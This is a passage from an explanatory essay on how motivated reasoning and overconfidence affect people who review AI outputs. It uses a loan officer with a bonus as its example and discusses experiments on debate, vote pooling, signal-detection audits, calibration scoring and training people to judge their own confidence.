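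She might do better to read both arguments and also ask the question from 1984. Reading both sides gives her more evidence, but she can still judge one side more strictly than the other. Asking whether she would accept an argument of the same quality if it favored default draws her attention to her own standard. Researchers have not yet tested this combination on people reviewing AI outputs.

The three teams also scored only people's verdicts. None asked judges whether they had noticed a bias in their own thinking, and a judge who moved from a wrong answer to a right one may have thought only that she had learned new facts. That may not matter to a bank that just wants better decisions, but the results don't show that an officer who has read both sides can tell when her bonus is influencing her. Like McKenna's students, she may judge her bias by how far she changed her mind, and become more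 confident that she is impartial after reading a strong argument that did not move her.

### Pooling several reviewers' verdicts

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether several judges do better than one. After the experiment, they sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met, and the researchers counted the majority's answer as the group's. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and in 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident members' votes, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

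Both methods gained 19.4 percentage points, but that gain measures how the debates changed the groups' votes. Measuring the effect of voting itself requires comparing the groups with single judges who had also read a debate. Those judges were right between 54% and 63% of the time in the three experiments that supplied the groups' members, so voting seems to have helped by a few points at most. Weighting the votes led only two more of the 72 groups to the right answer (47 against 45).

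In another part of the study, discussing the question after reading the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. People who talked in small online groups for three to ten minutes were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. People who discussed it with two AI systems instead went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a rise that chance could explain.

Voting cancels out mistakes when people make them for different reasons. If three reviewers judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, less often than any one reviewer. The groups in the experiment showed the same weakness. After the debate, the simple majority was right 83% of the time in groups where most members had started with a true general belief. In groups where most had started with a false one,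 it was right only 42% of the time, though this was still up from 19% before the debate.

A shared wish could do the same damage as a shared false belief. Three loan officers who earn bonuses for approving loans may each lean towards approval, and their unanimous vote would look like strong evidence that the applicant will repay. The bank would learn more from a panel that included people with nothing to gain from the loan, provided every member recorded a verdict before hearing anyone else's.

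## Checking past decisions for a double standard

The bank could also look for bias by checking whether the officer held predictions of repayment and default to the same standard in a few hundred past decisions. This check would not require her to know her own motives. McKenna's observers had only this kind of record, and they reported a bias that the participants did not report.

People also misjudge an AI's influence on them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a biased algorithm increased participants' bias as much as an accurate one increased their accuracy, yet participants reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. This is direct evidence about people working with AI, although the participants had no reason to want the biased algorithm's answers.

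### Would the opposite answer have passed?

To check a single decision, the officer can adapt the question from the 1984 experiment and ask, "Would I have accepted this output, on the same evidence, if its conclusion had been the opposite?"

A "no" does not prove that she is biased, since an officer who was 80% sure of repayment would overrule a prediction of default even with no bonus at stake. Motivated reasoning would affect how far she trusted the AI, so she should ask whether, if it had predicted repayment, she would have thought it as unreliable, made the same checks, and mentioned that it often misjudges small food businesses.

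The question is quick to ask, but the overseer has to predict how she would have behaved in a case that never happened, and she may expect to be fairer than she would have been.

### Facts presented as real and as hypothetical

In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) tested predictions of this kind by surveying 2,000 Americans on nine political issues, including climate change, gun control and taxes on the rich. Each person answered questions on five of them.

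In the questions on crime described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information*, participants read that the two largest cities with Democratic mayors had 6.7 murders per 100,000 people, then guessed the rate in the two largest cities with Republican mayors. One group then learned that the FBI's figure was 13.5 and said whether they thought Democratic mayors' policies led to more crime. A second group wasn't told the FBI's figure, but said what they would think if it were 13.5. A control group gave their opinion without seeing any figure.

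Across the nine issues, people who considered a fact as a hypothetical said it would noticeably change their opinions, but people who learned that the same fact was true gave almost the same opinions as the control group. The gap was largest when the fact was awkward for the person's own political side.

Distrust of the source is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because both groups read about the same figure from the same source. Republicans who doubted the FBI's statistics should have said that a hypothetical FBI figure would not move them either. But people may exaggerate how much any fact would change their minds, and considering three possible figures in turn may have suggested to the hypothetical group that their answers ought to differ. If everyone carried out only a small part of the change they predicted, whatever the fact, the gap would still be largest for the most surprising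 facts. Lilley and Wheaton counted a fact as unfavourable to a side if it was further from that side's typical guess, so unfavourable facts would tend to show a larger gap even if wishes played no part. Their evidence that wishes caused the gap is therefore good but not conclusive.

The experiment also included a possible remedy. At the end of the survey, people in the hypothetical group learned the true figure and gave their real opinions. On the exact question they had already answered hypothetically (for crime, whether Democratic mayors' policies cause it), they mostly kept to their earlier answers and showed little or no motivated reasoning. On a closely related question (for crime, whether the justice system should put rehabilitation before punishment), motivated reasoning was almost as strong as among people who had made no prediction. A week later, much of it had returned even on the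 first type of question, though it was still weaker than on the second.

Wheaton told UCLA Anderson Review that answering in advance "ties their hands". People may have stuck to their earlier answers only to avoid contradicting themselves, which would explain why the effect did not spread to related questions. Consistency may be good enough for an organisation that wants better decisions. Before opening the AI's output, the loan officer could write down how confident she will be of repayment if the AI predicts default, and how confident if it predicts repayment. Based on the AI's record, she should write 57% for the first and 92% for the second.

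But she would have to commit on every question that matters. An officer who promised to lower her estimate to 57% might do so and then decide that the bank should lend at lower odds than usual, or that a smaller loan would be safe. The participants in this study gave political opinions, so the evidence about oversight is indirect.

### Messages that should not change anyone's trust

Thaler designed an experiment that doesn't require knowing how much people ought to change their minds. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions with numerical answers. In one question, they were told that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, just before Barack Obama became president, and had to estimate the rate in 2016. Participants gave the median of their beliefs, which is the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

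Suppose a Republican answers 60. She then receives a message saying that the true figure is greater than 60. The message comes from either a source that is always right or one that is always wrong, and she has to say how likely it is that the truthful source sent it.

She puts the chance that the figure is above 60 at 50%, so she should expect a truthful source to send this message half the time. She should expect the same of an untruthful source, because it says "greater" whenever the figure is lower. The likelihood ratio is 1, so she can't learn anything about the source from this message, or from one saying "less than 60". She should trust both messages equally, however strong her views on crime are.

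On average, participants thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that did not. They trusted welcome messages about 4 points more, and unwelcome ones about 5 points less, than messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. When Thaler repeated the experiment a year later, the gap was 7.1 points on questions with the same wording and 3.5 points on the other political questions.

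Thaler's model treats a motive as if it were extra evidence. A person's new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio times a motive factor, which is 1 for someone with no bias. In this experiment the likelihood ratio is also 1, so if trust depends on the direction of the message, the motive factor must be responsible. The bakery loan lacks this safeguard, so the officer's 77% implies a motive factor of about 2.5 only if she really started at 80%.

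The design depends on people reporting their medians correctly. Some may have misunderstood the instruction, but the gap was about the same when a person's guess lay exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds. People may also have given a hasty first answer, then thought again when they saw the message and moved towards their party's view. This is harder to rule out, though they spent about as long on welcome messages (14.6 seconds on average) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds). A reviewer timing herself would therefore not have detected motivated reasoning.

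People showed little sign of noticing the bias. It did not shrink as they answered more questions, although accurate ratings improved their chance of a $10 bonus. When Thaler asked some of them to put a price on receiving a message, they valued messages on political and neutral topics equally, which suggests that they did not expect politics to distort their reading. In the repeat experiment, people scored about 66 points out of 100 on their ratings of political messages, but would have scored 75 by answering "50%" every time. Ordinary mistakes probably account for some of the gap, since people also read meaning into messages that carried none.

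Feedback might help overseers notice their own motivated reasoning. *Debiasing Motivated Reasoning Through Learning* (Thaler, 2019) registers a test in which people learn that they misjudged a message and say whether they think motivated reasoning played a part. *Debiasing Motivated Reasoning* (Ngangoue, Sticher and Thaler, 2023) registers a test that compares two kinds of feedback: some people learn what their mistake cost them, and others consider whether motivated reasoning caused it. Both registrations describe planned tests and report no results.

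A bank could use Thaler's design to test its officers. An officer would give her median estimate of the bakery's sales next year, a figure she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low, and then judge how far to trust a message that sales will be higher. Over many applicants, she should trust "higher" and "lower" messages equally. But the method works only for numerical questions, and ordinary AI outputs are not built around a reviewer's median estimate. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, developed a test that uses real information, such as endorsements of ballot propositions, and varies the order in which people see it. An unbiased reasoner should end with the same belief in either order. A difference suggests that what people learned first changed how they wanted to interpret the rest.

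### An audit of 200 outputs

For everyday AI outputs, the bank could compare the officer's decisions with known answers. Suppose it takes old files on loans whose outcomes it knows, runs the AI on them and chooses 200 of the predictions. Half predict repayment, which the officer welcomes because of her bonus, and half predict default. In each half, 50 predictions turned out right and 50 turned out wrong. The bank mixes these files in with her normal work. She knows that some of her files are tests, but not which ones, so she reviews each as if her bonus depended on it. The bank counts how often she flags a prediction as wrong. The results, which are invented, are as follows:

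| AI output | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome (predicts repayment) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Unwelcome (predicts default) | 42 of 50 (84%) | 14 of 50 (28%) | 1.58 | −0.21 |

She judged 75 of the 100 welcome outputs correctly and 78 of the 100 unwelcome ones. But she missed 40% of the errors in welcome outputs and only 16% of those in unwelcome ones, so comparing her accuracy alone would not reveal the double standard.

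Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates an overseer's skill from her standards. It assumes that each output gives her some impression that something is wrong, and that she flags the output if the impression is strong enough. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average, but some right outputs give stronger impressions than some wrong ones. Her skill, called discrimination or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and right outputs. Her standard, called the criterion, is how far her threshold for flagging lies above the midpoint between those averages. Both are in standard deviations, and the method assumes that impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for wrong and right outputs.

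She flagged 10% of the right outputs in the welcome group. The top 10% of a bell curve begins 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so her threshold is 1.28 above the average right output. She flagged 60% of the wrong ones, so her threshold is 0.25 below the average wrong output. Her d′ is the distance between the two averages, 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53. The midpoint between them is 0.77 above the average right output, so her threshold is 0.51 above the midpoint.

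The same steps for unwelcome outputs give a d′ of 1.58 and a criterion of −0.21. She was about equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones in both groups, but needed much less evidence to flag an unwelcome one. With welcome outputs, she both missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. If their errors had only been harder to spot, that would explain the extra misses but not the fewer false alarms.

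Researchers have measured criteria in this way among people reviewing AI decisions. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, reviewers judged whether two photographs showed the same person after seeing an algorithm's verdict. The verdict shifted their criterion by 0.45 when they did not know how accurate the algorithm was, and by 0.16 and 0.25 in two groups that did know. The officer's criterion moved by 0.72 between the two kinds of output. The reviewers' figures come from two separate studies, which may have differed in other ways, but they suggest that the bank should tell its officers how accurate the AI has been. The studies directly measured the algorithm's influence, but on people who had no reason to want either answer.

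The bank should also ask how much of the 24-percentage-point gap between her two rates of missed errors could be luck. The gap's standard error, which measures how much it would vary from one audit to another, is the square root of (0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 50) + (0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 50), or 8.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 7 to 41 points. The bank can be fairly sure that she misses more errors in welcome outputs, but not whether the difference is small or large. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would take about 144 wrong outputs of each kind.

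The audit gives stronger evidence that her criterion differs between the two kinds of output than that her skill is the same for both. The interval for the gap in criterion runs from about 0.3 to 1.1, which excludes zero. The interval for the gap in d′ runs from about −0.8 to 0.8, so she could be noticeably better at judging one kind of output than the other.

Ten outputs in each cell would be too few to tell whether an officer is biased. Suppose she missed four of ten errors in welcome outputs and two of ten in unwelcome ones. The interval for the difference in miss rates would run from about −19 to 59 points, which is consistent with a large bias towards welcome outputs, no bias, or a moderate bias against them. An officer who missed 28% of errors in both kinds of output would still show a gap of at least two errors, in either direction, in about 45% of audits this small. An officer who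 looks back over last week's decisions for signs of bias has even less evidence, because she does not yet know which of them were right.

Larger audits can mislead too. If the bank audits 20 even-handed officers, it should expect about one to show a statistically significant double standard by chance, so it should repeat the audit before accusing anyone. It should also use each officer's bonus terms to decide which outputs count as welcome before looking at the results, because a manager who sorts the outputs afterwards could find a pattern in almost any record.

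### When different standards are justified

The officer may have good reason to treat the two kinds of output differently, since one kind may be wrong more often in her normal work. If the bank's applicants and its AI are like those in the loan example, 57% of the predictions of default are wrong, compared with 8% of the predictions of repayment (5 of every 65). An officer who had learned this from experience should flag predictions of default more readily.

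If missing an error and raising a false alarm do equal harm, the theory gives the best criterion as the natural logarithm of the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones, divided by d′. The officer's criteria of 0.51 and −0.21 would be best if about 31% of welcome outputs and 58% of unwelcome ones were wrong. Her criterion for predictions of default is therefore almost exactly right for this bank. She even seems too strict with predictions of repayment, for which the best criterion would be about 1.6.

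Unequal losses from mistakes can also justify a difference. A bad loan may cost the bank far more than an unnecessary second look at a good one. Suppose missing a wrong prediction of repayment does 12 times as much harm as flagging a right one. This offsets the 12-to-1 odds that such a prediction is right. The best criterion for these predictions then falls from 1.6 to 0, so her criterion of 0.51 would be too lenient.

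Whether her double standard is a fault therefore depends on error rates and costs that the audit does not measure. The audit deliberately used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so it can't show how common errors are in practice. The bank should work out the error rates and costs from other records, preferably before the audit, because an officer who has just learned that she is lenient towards welcome outputs has a motive to decide that they are usually right.

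A loan officer may be too lenient with predictions of repayment because she mistakenly believes they are hardly ever wrong, which she might believe even without a bonus. To test whether the bonus affects her judgment, the bank could attach bonuses to a random half of the loans and tell her which ones. If she needs more evidence to flag a prediction of repayment when there is a bonus, her general beliefs about the AI cannot explain the difference, because they would apply equally to both halves.

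### Showing people their own record

An audit will change the officer's behaviour only if she accepts its findings. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) tested an AI system that gave people feedback on bias in their own decisions. The feedback often failed to motivate them, because they were confident that they were fair or disagreed with the system's definition of fairness. Fuller guidance, which encouraged them to review and adjust their decision criteria, worked better. It lowered their confidence in their decisions, and 19 of 49 people noticed biases in their own criteria. Telling the loan officer that she accepts thin evidence for repayment might therefore help more than accuracy figures alone, because it would give her something to change.

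People may also find a bias easier to see when they think the decisions are not theirs. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, tested this in nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In one, described in Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*, people rated how likely they were to rent various Airbnb listings. Each showed an average star rating and a host's name chosen to sound distinctively white or African American. Participants then read about research showing that a host's race can influence such likelihood ratings, looked at a set of them and judged from 1 to 7 how likely it was that race had affected those ratings.

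Some participants saw their own ratings, labelled as their own. Others saw their own ratings but believed an algorithm or another person had produced them, and still others saw the ratings of a real algorithm trained on theirs. People saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm than in ratings they knew to be their own, even when the ratings were identical. They saw about as much bias in an algorithm's ratings as in another person's. The same pattern held for age, gender and attractiveness.

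People thought star ratings, a legitimate reason for preferring a listing, had influenced the algorithm and themselves equally, so the label did not make them more critical of everything. The effect was strongest among people with a large bias blind spot. In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge explains the effect much as Pronin and her colleagues explained the blind spot, saying that people can judge an algorithm only by its outcomes. They may also find it less threatening to blame an algorithm.

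When two people judge identical ratings differently, at least one of them is wrong, but the difference does not show which. In one test, the researchers paid participants a bonus for matching the judgment of someone else who had seen the same ratings, but two people can agree on an exaggerated view. The last experiment provides better evidence. Participants could correct their own ratings, which the researchers attributed either to them or to an algorithm. Those who believed they were correcting an algorithm made more corrections, and the corrected ratings were less biased.

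This is encouraging, but the researchers had told participants which bias to look for. A bank could do the same only if it already suspected that an officer's bonus was biasing their decisions. The participants were also rating listings and drivers, not reviewing AI outputs. Most of the biases were social, such as those about race and age, which may come from stereotypes as easily as from wanting a particular conclusion.

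A bank should not keep deceiving its officers about whose decisions they are seeing, but it could honestly train a model on each officer's past decisions and show her what the model does. The experiments found the same effect with real algorithms. If the model repeatedly accepted thin evidence for repayment, she might criticise it more readily than she would herself. She could still blame the software, but the bank could make that harder by showing her original decisions next to the model's. Morewedge told Advanced Science News, in *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024), that even summaries of people's own decisions leave "a bit of a barrier", because people have motives to protect themselves.

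## Scoring your confidence, and training it

The audit scored the officer's verdicts only as right or wrong. If she also writes down how sure she is of each one, the bank can check whether her confidence is justified and perhaps teach her to judge it better. Researchers have tried such training on students, forecasters and intelligence analysts, and recently on people who had just worked with an AI.

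### What a confidence score measures

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove right. When a well-calibrated overseer says she is 70% confident, she is right about 70% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) distinguishes calibration from metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones.

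A person can have good calibration without good sensitivity, or the reverse. An officer who says 80% about every verdict and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't show which verdicts to check again. A colleague who says 99% whenever he is right and 95% whenever he is wrong has perfect sensitivity, but he is badly overconfident if he is often wrong. His problem is easier to fix because the bank can check how often he was right at each confidence level and adjust his figures, whereas adjusting the officer's identical 80s still wouldn't show which verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

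A common measure of sensitivity is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, so a verdict given with 80% confidence adds 0.04 if it is right (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it is wrong (0.8 squared). In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to break the score into three parts:

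Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the bank groups the officer's verdicts by her stated confidence. The reliability error is the average squared gap between her stated confidence and the share of verdicts she got right at that level, so a perfectly calibrated officer scores 0. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share she got right at each level and the share she got right overall. It is high when her confident verdicts are right much more often than her hesitant ones. Uncertainty is her overall share of right verdicts multiplied by her share of wrong ones, and does not depend on her stated confidence.

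### A perfect score and a double standard

Suppose the officer reviews 100 of the AI's predictions and says each time that she is 80% sure of her verdict. She is right 80 times, so her calibration is perfect. The bank then separates the predictions that suited her from those that did not. (The figures are invented.)

| Verdicts | Stated confidence | Share right | Reliability error | Brier score |
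|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |
| 50 on welcome outputs | 80% | 68% (34 of 50) | 0.0144 | 0.232 |
| 50 on unwelcome outputs | 80% | 92% (46 of 50) | 0.0144 | 0.088 |

She is 12 points too confident about welcome outputs and 12 points underconfident about unwelcome ones, so the errors cancel out in the pooled figures. If she knew this about herself, she would say 68% for the welcome outputs and 92% for the unwelcome ones. Her pooled reliability error would still be 0, but her resolution would rise from 0 to 0.0144, her Brier score would improve from 0.160 to 0.146, and her AUC would rise from 0.5 to 0.69. Poor resolution is therefore the only sign of the problem in the pooled scores, and it has many other causes.

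The split figures don't prove motivated reasoning either. Predictions of repayment may be harder to judge, and even an officer with no bonus might not realise it. The bank could rule out this explanation by attaching bonuses to loans at random, as before. Chance also makes the size of the 24-point gap uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 39 points.

Splitting the scores this way can also miss a double standard. In the earlier audit, the officer judged 75% of the welcome outputs and 78% of the unwelcome ones correctly. If she had reported 77% confidence every time, she would have looked well calibrated on both. To see her double standard, the bank would have needed to look separately at the outputs she accepted, where 69% of the welcome ones were right (45 of 65), compared with 82% of the unwelcome ones (36 of 44).

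### Self-assessment with an AI's help

Working with an AI may also change an officer's confidence. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. The participants averaged 13.0 right answers, compared with 9.5 among 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study. But on average they thought they had got 16.5 right.

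The researchers also fitted a statistical model to both groups, in which the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong among people who used the AI. This comparison is weak because the two groups came from different studies. A second experiment had its own comparison group and promised people extra money for estimating their scores accurately. The 245 people who used ChatGPT scored 13.3 and estimated 17.1, and the 207 who worked alone scored 9.7 and estimated 13.6. ChatGPT improved people's scores, but both groups overestimated by nearly four points. Their metacognitive sensitivity was similarly poor, with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.61. Koch (2026) concludes from this research in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI, but the second experiment, which is the better comparison, shows no such widening.

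The inflation may instead have come from overrating ChatGPT. After the first experiment, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems, but it averaged 13.7 in the researchers' own runs. Most participants said they had largely trusted its answers, and someone who overrates an AI and then follows it will also overrate the result. This looks more like a mistaken belief about the AI than a wish to have done well, although the experiment did not measure that wish. In both experiments, people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

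Confidence can also drift towards the level an AI displays. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 Americans predicted from short profiles whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 profiles alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged about 80%. Participants working alone were right 64% of the time, and practice did not make them more accurate.

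Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer afterwards. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence took them further from their true accuracy. At the start, more accurate participants had also been slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship almost disappeared in the later stages.

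The drift was just as large among people who only watched the AI make decisions. It was smaller among those who learned after each question whether they had been right. No group answered all 120 questions without an AI, so practice may explain some of the change, but it would not explain why some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident.

This is a problem for any organisation that wants to use confidence ratings to check its reviewers. On every question, Li and colleagues asked people for their own answer and confidence before showing them the AI's. This kept the AI's answer to that question from influencing their judgment, but they had already absorbed its general level of certainty from earlier questions. The loan officer's 80% may partly reflect the confidence her bank's software usually shows.

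When participants could revise their answers after seeing the AI's, they also seem to have moved their confidence toward the AI's most when they agreed with it. Their average confidence differed from the AI's by 3.3 points on final answers that matched its prediction and by 6.8 points on those that did not. If the same thing happens when a reviewer agrees with an output because she likes it, a confident AI would make her surer especially of outputs she likes. None of the participants had a reason to prefer an answer, so the experiment could not test this. The AI's wording may also affect a reviewer's confidence. Koch describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made them more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

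### Confidence and openness to correction

Overconfidence does more harm if it also stops people from noticing that they are wrong. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, tested this with a task where participants had nothing to gain from either answer. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots, judged whether it was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence. They then saw a second sample, which always moved in the same direction as the first, and answered again. The second sample was therefore useful evidence for anyone who had made a mistake.

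In the first of three small studies, with 28 people, the researchers altered the dots in a way that made people slightly more confident but no more accurate. People whose confidence rose more also tended to become less likely to change their minds (a correlation of −0.69). In another study, the researchers recorded magnetic brain activity in 25 people as they watched the second sample. The recordings showed that after a confident decision, the brain registered evidence for the decision but largely failed to register evidence against it. There was little bias after a hesitant decision.

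This is indirect evidence about oversight, but it shows that people can become closed to correction merely by being sure.

*Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* (Rollwage and Fleming, 2021) used computer simulations to study how much harm this does. Each simulated person made a decision from one piece of evidence, received a second piece and decided again. One group weighed the second piece correctly. A second group gave it extra weight if it supported their first decision and less if it did not, regardless of their confidence. A third group had the same bias in proportion to their confidence, as in the dots experiments.

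The bakery loan shows how the third group's rule works. On seeing the AI's prediction of default, an unbiased officer would divide her odds by 3 and go from 80% to 57%. In the simulations, the bias grows in proportion to how far confidence is above 50%. An officer at 80% is six tenths of the way from 50% to 100%, so with the bias at its maximum she gives the AI's prediction only four tenths of its proper weight. She divides her odds by 3 to the power of 0.4, or about 1.55, and ends at 72%. A colleague who starts at 60% gives the prediction eight tenths of its proper weight and ends at 38%, compared with 33% without the bias. If the bank lends only above 70%, the bias leads the first officer to approve a loan she would otherwise have rejected, while her colleague rejects it either way.

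Across many such decisions, unbiased people in the simulations were right about 85% of the time. A strong bias that ignored confidence lowered this to about 77%, while a bias that depended on confidence lowered it only slightly. With the confidence-dependent bias, people resisted correction mainly when they were right, provided their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy.

Rollwage and Fleming varied that condition using metacognitive efficiency, a measure that compares how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy with how well they do the task itself. A value of 1 means that their confidence makes full use of the evidence behind the decision. People with the confidence-dependent bias did worse than unbiased people when the value was below 1. They did better when it was above 1, because their confidence then drew on extra information, as when someone realises just after answering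 that she has made a mistake. The researchers also describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which dogmatic people were unusually confident after making errors. Across participants, those whose confidence tracked their accuracy less well also made less use of corrective evidence.

They suggest that training people to judge their own accuracy might reduce the harm from selective reasoning, including political polarisation, but they tested the idea only on simulated people, who had no wishes either. A wish could make matters worse by raising confidence before the second piece of evidence arrives. If an honest reading of the bakery file would have left the officer 60% confident, but wanting her bonus raised this to 80%, she would start out too confident and give less attention to the AI's warning.

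### Teaching calibration

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published an early attempt, *Training for calibration*, in 1980. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most programmes since then have combined teaching by an expert with feedback on each person's own record. Later ones have included automated training for forecasters and a course for intelligence analysts. The training often takes several sessions, and a trainer may need 100 or more judgments from someone to tell how miscalibrated that person is.

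Telling people after each judgment whether they were right takes much less effort, but according to the research that Hegeman and colleagues cite, it does not improve calibration. Neither does rewarding people with a scoring rule under which honest probabilities earn the most. One likely reason is that a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was well calibrated. If the officer says 80% and the applicant defaults, she may have been overconfident, or this may have been the one default in five she should have expected. She would have to keep a tally over many loans to find out.

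Feedback helped in the income experiment by limiting how far people's confidence drifted towards the AI's. That is a smaller benefit than improving calibration that was poor to begin with.

In November 2026, Hegeman and colleagues tested whether people could instead learn calibration just by watching an AI express uncertainty. They recruited 300 novices online to judge whether white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. After studying 40 examples, participants went through three phases. In the first, they gave the probability that each of 100 cells was a blast and learned the correct answer each time. In the second, they judged another 100 cells and saw an AI's prediction after each one. In the third, they judged 180 cells with neither feedback nor AI, and a better Brier score gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

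Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but the researchers displayed them in three ways. One group of 100 saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy because the researchers had trained it on people's probability judgments. Another 100 saw probabilities adjusted to match its real accuracy, so more than 80% of the probabilities they saw were at most 10% or at least 90%. The rest saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

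Only the cautious display improved people's calibration:

| What the AI displayed | Reliability error before | Change in reliability error by the final phase | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 | Fell to about 0.041 | 70% | +4 points |
| Probabilities matching its accuracy | 0.062 | Almost none | 69% | +3 points |
| Categories only | 0.067 | Almost none | 67% | +3 points |

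Participants began by using extreme probabilities far too often, with nearly half of their answers at most 10% or at least 90%. In the group that saw cautious probabilities, the share of such answers fell below 40%. This group was still overconfident afterwards, but considerably less so. In the fitted curves, when people in the group said 90%, the cell was a blast only about two thirds of the time before they saw the AI and about 77% of the time afterwards.

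They did not clearly become better at knowing which of their answers to doubt. Their resolution rose by 0.010, but the researchers could not distinguish this from the smaller changes in the other groups, and all three groups became slightly more accurate. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers rescaled everyone's answers to remove general overconfidence. People's judgments had become only slightly more informative, and no more so among those who had seen probabilities than among those who had seen only categories. Participants had learned to be less sure in general, but not which cells deserved more or less confidence.

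As in the income experiment, people picked up the AI's general level of certainty. In both studies, this made most people's calibration worse when the AI was more confident than their own accuracy justified, and better when it was cautious. The highly certain display did not make the novices more overconfident, perhaps because their confidence was already close to the level it showed.

The best display for training a reviewer could be a poor one for helping her with today's case. She needs to know how reliable the AI is, and the cautious display understated that. Hegeman and colleagues point to earlier research in which people made better decisions when an AI expressed more certainty than was justified, because they trusted it more. They also say that their own results do not justify secretly misreporting an AI's uncertainty, and that any altered display for teaching should be explicit.

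The experiment used novices and a single visual task in one session, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasts or carries over to reading loan files. The participants also had no reason to hope a particular cell was healthy.

Metacognitive sensitivity may be harder to teach than calibration. Sharp, Cutler and Penrod reported in 1988 that feedback on performance improved the resolution of confidence judgments. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a study of 704 people, some of whom received feedback designed to make them reflect on their own thinking as they used an AI assistant. Those who received this feedback did not predict their final test scores significantly better than the other groups, and their confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. People in every group also slightly underestimated their scores, so people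 don't always overestimate themselves as Fernandes and colleagues' participants did.

### Who gains from an AI's advice

Another reason to train calibration is that well-calibrated people may make better use of AI, because they know when they are likely to be wrong and so when to listen to it. Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested this in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2025), in which online participants classified images. According to Martin's summary in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), people with less ability gained more from the AI, and among people of equal ability, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more.

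Martin then examined 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without an AI. Those who were less accurate on their own improved more with the AI, and this pattern became stronger and statistically significant once he accounted for their calibration. Part of the pattern could be luck, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on the unassisted X-rays will probably do better on the next set, with or without an AI.

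Other studies support the idea, but each has a weakness. When the AI acted as an adviser in the income experiment, people with poorer calibration more often kept a wrong answer after the AI had given them the right one (a correlation of 0.34), and their final decisions were less accurate (a correlation of −0.22). But these correlations do not control for how good people were at the task. A participant who reports 75% confidence and is right 55% of the time is both worse calibrated and more often wrong than one who reports 75% and is right 70% of the time, even if neither sees the AI's answers.

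An experiment that changes people's calibration avoids this problem. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), Ma, Wang and colleagues helped some participants calibrate their confidence before working with an AI. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than the others to follow whichever of the two was more confident. Their final accuracy was higher than the AI's 75%, while participants without the help did no better than the AI. However, those who received the help were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's advice. Ma and colleagues think that both the better first answers and the more sensible use of advice may have contributed to the higher final accuracy.

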